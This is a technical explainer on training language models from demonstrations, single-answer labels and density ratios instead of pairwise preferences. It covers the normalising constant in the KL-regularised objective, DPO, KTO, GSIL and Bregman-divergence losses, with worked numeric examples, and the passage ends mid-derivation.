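# Training language models without pairwise preference data: losses, signals and assumptions

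## Why the usual preference loss needs two answers to each prompt

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it to predict a large body of writing, then train it again to give answers that suit its users. The second stage needs a record of which answers people want. The standard record is the pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Other records are often cheaper or already available, such as expert-written answers, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, numerical grades, the results of running a program against its tests, and written criticism. Methods that learn from these do not need a second answer to the same prompt, but much of their mathematics concerns how to handle one unknown number for each prompt, which a comparison would remove.

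### Demonstrations, rewards and the reference model

Write x for a prompt and y for a complete answer. The model in training is then a probability distribution over answers, π(y|x), and researchers call it the policy, a word from reinforcement learning. The plainest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Someone writes or selects a good answer, known as a demonstration, and training lowers the loss

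−log π(y|x)

averaged over all the demonstrations, so that the policy gives them more probability. This is the same prediction task as before, on better text. Nothing in the loss marks any answer as bad.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared this kind of imitation with training a model to tell better answers from worse ones, using models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Learning to tell answers apart worked much better than imitation when the data graded quality on a scale, such as the popularity of a forum answer. The two approaches performed about equally well when the data had only two labels, such as code that passes or fails its tests. This result supports graded comparisons, but it concerns models that judge answers and predates most single-answer losses for training the policy itself.

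*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) describes the pipeline that made comparisons standard. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors also ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned from those rankings to assign a single number, the reward r(x,y), to any answer y to a prompt x. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model, called the policy, to produce answers with higher rewards. OpenAI's labelers preferred the largest resulting model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

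A reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, so developers do not let the policy chase the reward without limit. They keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model π_ref, usually from just after supervised fine-tuning, and charge the policy for moving away:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is an average over answers that the policy generates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the same answers, of the log-ratio

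log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x),

which measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The coefficient β sets the price: a large β holds the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets the reward dominate.

The reward r need not come from human raters. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same objective for training on human preferences and on checkable results, and only the source of r differs. The constant in the next step therefore appears whatever the signal is.

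### The best policy and the constant inside it

For a fixed reward the objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Divide the objective by β and flip its sign. The task is now to minimise the policy's average of

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β.

The last two terms are together minus the logarithm of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). That product looks almost like a probability distribution over answers, except that its values do not add up to one. Call their sum Z(x):

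Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself. Its probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled to sum to one.

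Z(x) is the normalising constant, also known as the partition function. It cannot be computed exactly for a language model because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of twenty tokens. Z(x) is also hard to estimate by sampling. It equals the average of exp(r/β) over answers from the reference model, and the exponential lets a few rare answers with high rewards dominate that average. At β = 0.1, the default value of Rafailov and colleagues, an answer whose reward is higher by one contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a usable estimate at that β takes about 10⁴⁰ samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution.

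A case with only three possible answers shows what the constant does. Let β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793, whose logarithm is 1.027, so every log-ratio is the reward minus 1.027. Answer A has a reward of 2 and a log-ratio of 0.973. Answer B has a reward of 1 and a log-ratio of -0.027, so the best policy makes it slightly less likely than before even though its reward is positive. This happens because probabilities must sum to 1, and A's gain has to be offset by losses for other answers. The gap between A and B is exactly 1 in both the reward and log-ratio columns.

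### How a second answer cancels the constant

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

To use this with comparisons, one needs an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Statisticians have long used it to rank players from the results of their matches. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

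σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. In the example, a rater would choose A over B with probability 0.73 and A over C with probability 0.88. The model cannot represent circular preferences. More important here, its predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes none of them. OpenAI therefore had to shift its reward model by hand before reinforcement learning, so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average.

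Rafailov and colleagues put the expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model. Writing ρ₁ and ρ₂ for the log-ratios of the two answers under the optimal policy, the difference becomes

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = [β·ρ₁ + β·log Z(x)] − [β·ρ₂ + β·log Z(x)] = β·ρ₁ − β·ρ₂.

Z(x) cancels in this line because both answers belong to the same prompt, so both brackets contain the same constant. If the answers came from two different prompts, an unknown term log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂) would remain.

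What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can look up. Let the policy in training stand in for π*, write y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, and the likelihood of the rater's choices gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

−log σ( β · [log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l] )

Developers can minimise the DPO loss on a fixed dataset, without a separate reward model or generating answers during training. In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts won about 61% of comparisons with the reference summaries, with GPT-4 as judge. Summaries from PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, won 57%.

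The cancellation has a drawback, because the loss constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios and not their individual values. For the pair A and B, log-ratios of −3 and −4 give exactly the same loss as the optimal 0.973 and −0.027, but they leave A with a probability of 1%, B with about half that, and C, the worst answer, with the remaining 98%. Comparisons that include C would rule this out, but real datasets compare only a tiny fraction of possible answers. As a result, according to Matrenok and colleagues, pairwise training often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and the lost probability moves to text outside the data. They also object that the loss pushes against one of the answers even when both are better than anything the current policy writes.

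### What a label on one answer leaves out

Suppose the record contains only answer A and its score, 2. The obvious loss would push A's log-ratio towards 2. Reaching 2 would require A to have a probability of 0.2 × e² = 1.478, which is impossible. If all three answers had scores and the policy matched each of them in this way, its probabilities would add up to 2.793, which is Z. The right log-ratio for A is 0.973. The difference of 1.027 depends on the rewards of B and C, which the record doesn't contain.

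Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes neither the optimal policy nor the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and that exactly one of the rewards related by such shifts has Z(x) = 1. In the example, that reward assigns 0.973, −0.027 and −1.027. A comparison holds equally for every shifted version, so DPO can use the normalised one, and the size of the shift isn't needed. The size does matter when the data give an answer a score of 2, because that score is correct for only one version.

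Methods that learn from single answers deal with log Z(x) in one of four ways. One is to choose a reward for which Z(x) equals one. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this by defining the reward as the logarithm of a density ratio, which is the probability of an answer among the demonstrations divided by its probability under the current policy.

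One can also replace the constant with a reference point that is easier to estimate. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on labels of good and bad, and measure each answer's log-ratio against an estimate of how far the policy has moved overall. Some substitutes are cruder. According to Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, the practical losses of two earlier methods, SPPO and GPO, simply set the constant to one half and to zero. Zhang also derives what an exact substitute has to contain:

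β · log Z(x) = average reward of the reference model's answers + β · KL(π_ref ‖ π*)

For the three answers above, the average reward is 0.7 and the divergence is 0.327, which sum to 1.027. Zhang's method replaces the unknown π* with the current policy and uses whichever copy of the policy generated the data as its reference model. A single answer still does not provide the average reward, so Zhang works token by token with the advantage, which averages to zero by construction because it is the expected reward after a token minus the expected reward before it.

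A third option is to learn the constant. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) replaces it with a value function, trained alongside the policy on single answers with scores. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) does something similar for problems with checkable solutions. There the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward in Zhang's formula is the proportion of attempts that succeed, and the learned constant also reflects how hard the question is.

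Finally, one can compute Z(x) by first changing the reward. Matrenok and colleagues replace each raw score with the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. If the raw scores are continuous, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, however the raw scores were distributed. Z(x) then equals β(e^(1/β) − 1), so the 10⁴⁰ samples are no longer necessary.

### Rankings, and three meanings of "pairwise"

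Ranking more than two answers still requires several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs, giving between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. The Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, instead treats the whole ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best answer from the set, then the best of those left, each time with probability proportional to exp(reward). In the example, A comes first with probability e²/(e² + e + 1), about 0.67. Rafailov and colleagues show that the constant cancels here too, because rewriting the rewards as log-ratios multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor.

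In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) derive losses for data in which raters pick the single best answer from a set or list their top few. These losses keep information that converting the choices into pairs can distort or discard. Log-ratios still enter each loss only as differences between two answers to the same prompt. "Beyond pairwise" here means more answers per prompt, whereas the methods described next are designed to work with one.

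The word "pairwise" causes confusion because it can describe how people collected the data, the form of the loss, or the assumed model of preference, and a method can be pairwise in one sense but not another. DPO is pairwise in all three. REBEL, which Matrenok and colleagues use for comparison, fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two numerical rewards. Its loss is pairwise, but it doesn't require a rater to choose between the answers or assume a Bradley–Terry model. DIL, introduced in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), starts from ordinary comparisons but has a loss that isn't pairwise. It pools the preferred answers into one sample and the rejected answers into another, and adds up a separate term for each answer.

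| Method | Data | Loss | Assumed model of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | two answers, one preferred | difference of two log-ratios | Bradley–Terry |
| REBEL | two answers, each with a score | difference of two log-ratios | none |
| DIL | two answers, one preferred | one answer per term | no Bradley–Terry assumption |
| KTO | one answer, good or bad | one answer against a reference point | a value function based on Kahneman and Tversky's work |

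Data that began as pairs may account for part of the published score of a loss that can work without them, so the data column is especially worth checking when reading results. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran many of their tests of KTO on existing preference datasets, splitting n comparisons into 2n separate labels. They added runs with only one answer per prompt to find out whether the hidden pairing had helped.

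### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) matches each direction to one of the training methods above. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward direction, KL(π_data ‖ π), where π_data is the distribution of the demonstrations and the average is over the data. Maximising the reward objective with its penalty minimises the reverse direction, KL(π ‖ π*), where the average is over the policy's own answers.

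Suppose demonstrators give each of two good answers 49.5% of the time and a bad answer 1% of the time. Suppose also that the policy is too limited to copy these proportions, and can only spread its probability evenly over the three answers or always give the first good one.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| one third on each answer | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| always the first good answer | infinite | 0.70 |

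Forward KL is lower for the even spread, even though that policy produces the bad answer a third of the time. The narrow policy gives zero probability to an answer that occurs in the data, which makes forward KL infinite. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow policy. An answer that the policy never gives adds nothing to the average, so dropping the second good answer raises reverse KL only a little, while often giving an answer that is rare in the data raises it a lot. Researchers call the forward behaviour mass-covering and the reverse behaviour mode-seeking.

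In practice, the two directions of the divergence lead to different policies, though they would lead to the same one with unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to match any distribution. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both during reinforcement learning and found that raising β sharply reduced the reverse divergence from the reference model, while the forward divergence fell much more slowly. The penalty kept the policy's answers likely under the reference model but did not preserve the full range of the reference model's answers.

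Researchers disagree about which direction of the KL divergence is better for learning from demonstrations. In their paper on demonstrations, Xiao and colleagues argue for reverse KL, reasoning that an assistant needs to give some good answer reliably and gains little from covering the long tail of what people write. An experiment in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) favors forward KL, at least for new knowledge. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model to match a teacher version of itself and changed only the direction of the divergence. On news the model had not known, accuracy reached 38% with forward KL and 11% with reverse KL. On tool use, where the model before this training already scored 34%, the gap was smaller, with 66% for forward KL and 56% for reverse KL. A plausible reason is that reverse KL averages over what the model already generates, so a model that almost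 never produces a new fact gets almost no training signal towards it. The case for reverse KL is therefore strongest where the model can already produce good answers and needs to produce them more often.

Reverse KL also raises a practical problem, because minimizing KL(π ‖ π_data) requires the probabilities under π_data of answers sampled from the policy, and a finite set of demonstrations does not provide them. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because its loss, −log π(y|x), can be computed from the demonstrations and the policy alone.

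## How a density ratio removes the normalising constant

With demonstrations and samples from a model, one can estimate how much more often an answer occurs among the demonstrations than among the model's answers. Xiao and colleagues use the logarithm of this density ratio as the reward, which makes the normalising constant equal to one for every prompt.

### A reward with nothing left to normalise

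Call the model that generates the comparison answers the sampler, π_s. It is usually the reference model or the policy from an earlier round, and it stays fixed during training. Imitation by reverse KL means minimising the policy's average of

log π(y|x) − log π_data(y|x).

Subtracting log π_s(y|x) from both terms leaves their difference unchanged. Flipping the sign then turns the task into

maximise E[log π_data(y|x) − log π_s(y|x)] − KL(π ‖ π_s)

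where E is again an average over the policy's own answers. This is the usual reward objective with β = 1, the sampler as reference model, and the reward

r(x,y) = log[π_data(y|x) / π_s(y|x)].

This reward, which no rater supplied, is positive for answers that demonstrators give more often than the sampler does and negative for answers that they give less often.

The best policy for any reward is π_s(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)) / Z(x). Here the exponential undoes the logarithm, and the sampler's probabilities cancel:

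Z(x) = Σ_y π_s(y|x) · π_data(y|x) / π_s(y|x) = Σ_y π_data(y|x) = 1

Xiao and colleagues call this optimum "self-normalized". Statisticians know the same fact as a property of ratios. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) explains that the true ratio averages to one under the denominator distribution because the numerator distribution sums to one. The cancellation requires the sampler to give some probability to every answer in the data. Language models meet this condition in principle because they give every token a positive probability, but generation settings that cut off unlikely tokens break it.

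Take three possible answers again, with the same sampler as before.

| Answer | Sampler | Demonstrations | Ratio | Reward (log of ratio) | Sampler × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.099 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.1 |

The last column adds up to 1, so the log-ratio of the optimal policy equals the reward exactly. For A, it is log(0.6/0.2) = 1.099. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the same three answers, the sum was 2.793 and every log-ratio was 1.027 less than its reward.

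That the best policy is π_data was clear from the start, because reverse KL is zero only there. The derivation is useful for the equation it leaves behind,

log π*(y|x) − log π_s(y|x) = r(x,y),

which has no unknown term. Anyone who can estimate the ratio for one answer knows what that answer's log-ratio should be.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Xiao and colleagues use a classifier to estimate the ratio. They reject the alternative of fitting a model to the demonstrations and dividing its probabilities by the sampler's, because estimating the two distributions separately lets errors accumulate.

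Suppose someone mixes 1,000 demonstrations for one prompt with 1,000 answers from the sampler and trains a classifier to tell which source each answer came from. Answer A occurs 600 times among the demonstrations and 200 times among the samples, so the best the classifier can do is to give any A a probability of 600/800, or 0.75, of being a demonstration. The odds are 3 to 1, and 3 is the density ratio. For C the odds are 100 to 500, or 0.2. In general the best classifier outputs

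c(x,y) = π_data(y|x) / [π_data(y|x) + π_s(y|x)],

and c/(1 − c) is the ratio. Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, derive this from Bayes' rule and include the correction for unequal samples: if there are α times as many demonstrations as samples, the odds are α times the ratio.

Logistic regression finds these odds. It gives each answer a score s, reads σ(s) as the probability that the answer is a demonstration, and minimises

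−E_data[log σ(s)] − E_s[log(1 − σ(s))],

where the two averages run over the demonstrations and the sampler's answers. For a given answer the derivative is zero when π_data · (1 − σ(s)) = π_s · σ(s), which rearranges to e^s = π_data/π_s. The best score is therefore the log of the ratio, which is the reward.

The counting argument assumes that the same answer turns up many times, but real answers are long and almost never repeat, so the classifier has to generalise from similar ones. *Generative Adversarial Nets from a Density Ratio Estimation Perspective* (2016) points out that ratio estimation works best when the two distributions overlap, whereas classification is easiest when they are far apart. If human answers differ from model answers in some trivial way, such as formatting, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly while estimating the ratio very inaccurately. The identity Z(x)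 = 1 applies to the true ratio and does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

### Making the policy its own classifier

Earlier imitation learning methods kept the classifier as a separate network, and alternated between training it and using reinforcement learning to make the policy fool it. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, noticed that part of the classifier need not be learned when the generating model's probabilities are available, because one of the two distributions in the formula for c is then known. They modelled the other, the data distribution, as exp(−cost)/Z. Subtracting the known log-probability from the classifier's input left an ordinary logistic classifier whose bias term, log Z, still had to be estimated in training.

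A language model's probabilities already sum to one for every prompt. If the policy itself stands in for the data distribution, there is no bias left to estimate, and the classifier's score is simply the policy's log-ratio against the sampler:

s(x,y) = log π(y|x) − log π_s(y|x)

Putting this score into the logistic loss gives the central case of the method of Xiao and colleagues:

−E_data[log σ(log-ratio)] − E_s[log(1 − σ(log-ratio))]

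The classifier's only parameters are now the policy's, so training it to separate the two sources changes the policy. At the minimum, each log-ratio equals the log of the density ratio, so the policy equals π_data. The original objective required reinforcement learning because it averages over the policy's own answers, which change with every update. The new loss averages over fixed text instead, using the demonstrations and a set of answers the sampler generated beforehand.

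### Why one answer per term is enough

Each term of this loss can contain a single answer because the target for each log-ratio is a fixed number. For example, the log-ratio of A should reach 1.099 whatever the current log-ratios of B and C are. The dataset can therefore include a demonstration for one prompt and a sample for another without pairing them.

SPIN, the method of *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), uses the same two kinds of text but pairs the demonstration for each prompt with a sample. It then applies the DPO loss as though a rater had preferred the demonstration. In their later paper on imitation learning and RLHF, Xiao and colleagues explain that a pairwise estimator of this kind finds the log of the ratio only up to a term c(x) that depends on the prompt. SPIN therefore shares DPO's drawback. If the log-ratio of every answer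 in its dataset fell by 5, its loss would stay the same, whereas the single-answer loss would rise for the demonstrations because it trains each log-ratio towards a definite value.

This contrast has a precedent in noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to tell real data from random noise to avoid computing a normalising sum. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, studied models that give a word y in a context x a raw score, which must be divided by the normalising sum Z(x) to become a probability. They compared a classification loss, which trains the model to label individual words as real or noise, with a ranking loss, which trains it to pick the real word out of a set for the same context. The ranking loss is statistically consistent, meaning that with enough data it converges to the true probabilities, even if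 Z(x) varies between contexts. They proved that the classification loss is consistent when Z(x) is the same for all contexts, but can fail otherwise.

This condition is hard for raw scores to meet, because the number of contexts grows exponentially with their length and the same parameters have to satisfy it for all of them. Ma and Collins recount that Mnih and Teh, in 2012, began with a separate constant for each context, found that hard to maintain, and set all the constants to zero. This worked well, though they had no justification for it. A language model used as its own classifier meets the condition by construction, as long as the score is the plain log-ratio.

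### What a scaling factor and a shift do

In practice the score is rarely the plain log-ratio. Xiao and colleagues use

s(x,y) = β · log-ratio + γ

and, in their experiments, choose β from 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and γ from 0, 1 and 2. Write ρ for the true density ratio. The logistic loss still wants the score to equal log ρ, and solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = π_s(y|x) · ρ^(1/β) · e^(−γ/β).

With β = 0.5 and γ = 0, the loss's target for each answer is the square of its ratio. The squares are 9, 1 and 0.04, and multiplying them by the sampler's probabilities gives 1.8, 0.3 and 0.02. These add up to 2.12 rather than one, so no policy can match the target for all three answers. The total is about 11,800 at β = 0.1 and 0.87 at β = 2. Whenever the data differ from the sampler, β = 1 is the only scale at which the total is one without a shift.

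The total of 2.12 is the normalising constant, which has reappeared. With a reward of log ρ and a KL penalty of strength β, the constant is Z(x) = Σ π_s · ρ^(1/β), which is one when β = 1 and is otherwise an unknown sum over all answers. A shift of γ = β · log Z(x), here 0.376, would cancel it. But for a prompt on which the sampler already matches the demonstrators, every ratio is 1 and the correct shift is 0. No single γ is correct for both prompts, and setting a separate γ for each prompt would require the unknown Z(x). In the terms of Ma and Collins, the scaled classifier has a normalising constant that varies with the context.

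The shift γ is justified only when the loss weights demonstrations and samples differently. If demonstrations carry α times the weight of samples, Bayes' rule gives γ = log α, and the unconstrained solution again sums to one. Xiao and colleagues introduce γ as a weight of this kind, but their loss weights the two averages equally, so the correct value is 0. With β = 1 and γ = 1, the unconstrained solution sums to only 0.37.

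A policy's probabilities must sum to one, so training reaches a compromise. For the three answers, minimising each loss over all valid policies gives that compromise.

| Loss | β | γ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, single answers | 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Logistic, single answers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.756 | 0.225 | 0.019 |
| Logistic, single answers | 1 | 1 | 0.834 | 0.127 | 0.040 |
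| Logistic, pairs (SPIN) | 0.5 | none | 0.849 | 0.142 | 0.009 |

Only the first row reproduces the demonstrations. The SPIN row is exactly the squared ratios divided by 2.12, which matches a theorem in the SPIN paper that the optimum is proportional to π_s · ρ^(1/β). A pairwise loss can reach this solution because the normalising constant cancels between the two answers. The single-answer loss at β = 0.5 does not reproduce the demonstrations or reach the solution of the KL-penalised objective.

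All three altered losses overshoot, producing policies that give answer C between 1% and 4% of the time, while demonstrators give it 10% of the time. That may well be an advantage if C is a mistake that demonstrators sometimes make, and Xiao and colleagues report that a small β and a larger γ tended to raise benchmark scores. But the identity cannot explain those gains, because it does not hold in the settings that produced them. The guarantee that the policy converges to the demonstrators' distribution does not hold in those settings either.

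### Which losses recover the ratio

Logistic regression is one of many ways to estimate a density ratio. A common framework for them is the Bregman divergence. Choose a strictly convex curve h, and let ρ̂ be the estimate of the true ratio ρ. The divergence between them is

h(ρ) − h(ρ̂) − h′(ρ̂) · (ρ − ρ̂),

the height of the curve at the true ratio above the tangent drawn at the estimate. It is zero only when the two are equal. Averaging it over the sampler's answers gives a measure of error, but one that contains the unknown ρ. Fortunately, multiplying any quantity by ρ and averaging over the sampler is the same as averaging that quantity over the data. Expanding the divergence therefore gives

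E_s[h′(ρ̂) · ρ̂ − h(ρ̂)] − E_data[h′(ρ̂)] + a constant,

and the constant does not depend on the estimate. What remains is two separate averages, one over samples and one over demonstrations, so each curve h yields a loss on single answers. For h(ρ) = (ρ − 1)²/2 the result is half the average of ρ̂² over samples, minus the average of ρ̂ over demonstrations. This is least-squares importance fitting (LSIF). The curve ρ log ρ − ρ gives the loss of the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP).

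A loss recovers the score f that minimises the sum of its demonstration term, weighted by π_data, and its sample term, weighted by π_s. Setting the derivative of this sum with respect to f to zero gives −π_data + π_s · e^f = 0 for KLIEP and −π_data · e^f + π_s · e^(2f) = 0 for LSIF. Both have the solution e^f = ρ. Here are the six losses that Xiao and colleagues list, with the weights, up to constant factors, that Menon and Ong derive for errors at different sizes of the ratio.

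| Loss | Term for a demonstration | Term for a sample | Best score f | Weight on errors near ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−f)) | log(1 + e^f) | log ρ | 1/(ρ(1 + ρ)) |
| Brier | (1 − σ(f))² | σ(f)² | log ρ | 1/(1 + ρ)³ |
| Exponential | e^(−f/2) | e^(f/2) | log ρ | 1/ρ^(3/2) |
| KLIEP | −f | e^f | log ρ | 1/ρ |
| LSIF | −e^f | ½ e^(2f) | log ρ | 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − f) | max(0, 1 + f) | 1 if ρ > 1, −1 if ρ < 1 | none |

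The hinge loss is the exception, because its minimum depends only on the sign of π_s − π_data. Between −1 and 1 its weighted sum is a straight line with that slope, so the minimum is at f = 1 if the slope is negative and at f = −1 if it is positive. For the three answers, the loss is minimised at f = 1 for A, at f = −1 for C, and anywhere between −1 and 1 for B. The resulting policy is 0.544, 0.272 and 0.184. If the demonstrators' probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the policy would be the same, because A would still be more common in the data than under π_s, and C less common. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, show that no transformation of the score fixes this, but squaring the hinge does.

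Xiao and colleagues write that "any binary losses for density ratio estimation" fit their framework, including the hinge. Menon and Ong's theorem covers only strictly proper composite losses, those whose best score determines the class probability through an invertible function. It shows that minimising such a loss minimises a Bregman divergence to the true ratio. Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, proves the converse, that for a given curve h and a given way of turning scores into ratios, only one form of loss minimises the corresponding divergence. The hinge variant nevertheless beat supervised fine-tuning on five of the six benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues used, so a loss can be useful without recovering the ratio, though the derivation doesn't explain why.

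With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the other five losses agree. In practice, they differ in how they weight errors, as the last column of the table shows. Logistic loss puts 55 times less weight on errors near a ratio of 10 than on errors near 1. A ratio of 10 means that demonstrators give an answer ten times as often as the model does, so logistic loss estimates the ratio least accurately for the answers the model most needs to learn. Zellinger designed losses with the opposite emphasis, but tested them on adapting classifiers to new domains, not on training language models.

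LSIF weights all ratios equally but is fragile on long answers. A sample with a log-ratio of 20 adds ½e⁴⁰, about 10¹⁷, to the LSIF loss, but would add only about 20 to the logistic loss. Xiao and colleagues, who use LSIF in their later paper, average the log-probabilities over each answer's tokens to avoid a length bias, which also keeps the exponentials small. But this amounts to setting β to one divided by the number of tokens, so the scaling problem returns with a different β for each length.

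Later papers extend this framework. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) uses a family of curves that moves smoothly from KLIEP to LSIF. *BSO* (2026) applies ratio matching to safety training, and *TokenRatio* (2026) applies it to individual tokens. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) replaces the sampler's answers with answers labelled bad.

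### The loss is not reverse KL

The derivation starts from reverse KL, and Xiao and colleagues credit their method with reverse KL's mode-seeking behaviour. But replacing the ideal policy with the trainable one changes the objective. Reverse KL and the Bregman divergences all have their minimum at π_data, so the change makes no difference if the policy can match the data exactly. If it cannot, training favours the policy with the smallest value of the chosen Bregman divergence, which may not be the one with the smallest reverse KL.

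When the score is the policy's log-ratio, f = log(π/π_s), KLIEP's term for samples is the average of e^f = π/π_s over the sampler π_s. This average equals Σπ = 1 for every policy. The remaining term is the average of −log π over the demonstrations, plus a constant. So in expectation, the KLIEP variant with β = 1 and γ = 0 is supervised fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL.

In the earlier example with two good answers and a rare bad one, reverse KL was lower for the narrow policy, which always gives the first good answer, than for the even spread. With a sampler that picks all three answers equally often, every loss in the table is lower for the even spread. Brier loss is 0.50 for the spread and 0.72 for the narrow policy, LSIF is −0.50 against 0.02, and the other four losses are infinite for the narrow policy.

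Finn and colleagues' account of adversarial imitation helps explain the result. They argue that the policy is mode-seeking as long as the network that models the data is more flexible than the policy. The more flexible network learns the whole distribution, and the policy is then fitted by reverse KL to the part it can represent. Making the policy its own classifier removes the second network and therefore the difference in flexibility. If models trained this way do concentrate on fewer answers than supervised fine-tuned models, the more likely cause is a β below one.

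## Training on demonstrations against the model's own answers

To turn the classifier loss into a training method, someone has to decide which copy of the model writes the comparison answers and how long to keep them. Xiao and colleagues named their version generalized self-imitation learning (GSIL). It usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and each round has three steps:

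1. Freeze a copy of the current policy as the sampler, and generate an answer to every prompt in the demonstration set.
2. Train the policy to raise the log-ratios of the demonstrations and lower those of the sampler's answers.
3. Stop, or make the trained policy the new sampler and begin another round.

Training treats the demonstrators' answers as good and the model's own answers as bad, without anyone rating them.

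### The weight on each answer

With the logistic loss and the score f = β · log-ratio + γ, step 2 minimises

−E_data[log σ(f)] − E_s[log(1 − σ(f))].

Its gradient is

−β · E_data[(1 − σ(f)) · ∇log π(y|x)] + β · E_s[σ(f) · ∇log π(y|x)],

where ∇log π(y|x) is the change to the network's parameters that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Training moves against the gradient. Each demonstration therefore gets an upward push of strength β(1 − σ(f)), and each of the model's own answers gets a downward push of strength βσ(f). In both cases the strength is β times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong source, so an answer that it already places correctly hardly affects training.

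The weight on each answer's gradient cannot exceed β. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) explain why such a limit helps in a closely related loss. It prevents a few answers from dominating a batch. The common remedy of shrinking large gradients doesn't, because it is applied after those answers have set the gradient's direction.

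The weights also cast doubt on Xiao and colleagues' explanation that a higher γ improves scores by putting more emphasis on the demonstrations. In the loss as they write it, a higher γ reduces the push on demonstrations. At the start of a round every log-ratio is zero, so both pushes are 0.5β when γ = 0. When γ = 2, the largest value they tried, the push is 0.12β on demonstrations and 0.88β on the model's own answers.

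### The first step is supervised fine-tuning

When a round begins, the policy and the sampler are the same model, so the second term of the gradient averages ∇log π over the policy's own answers. That average is zero:

Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

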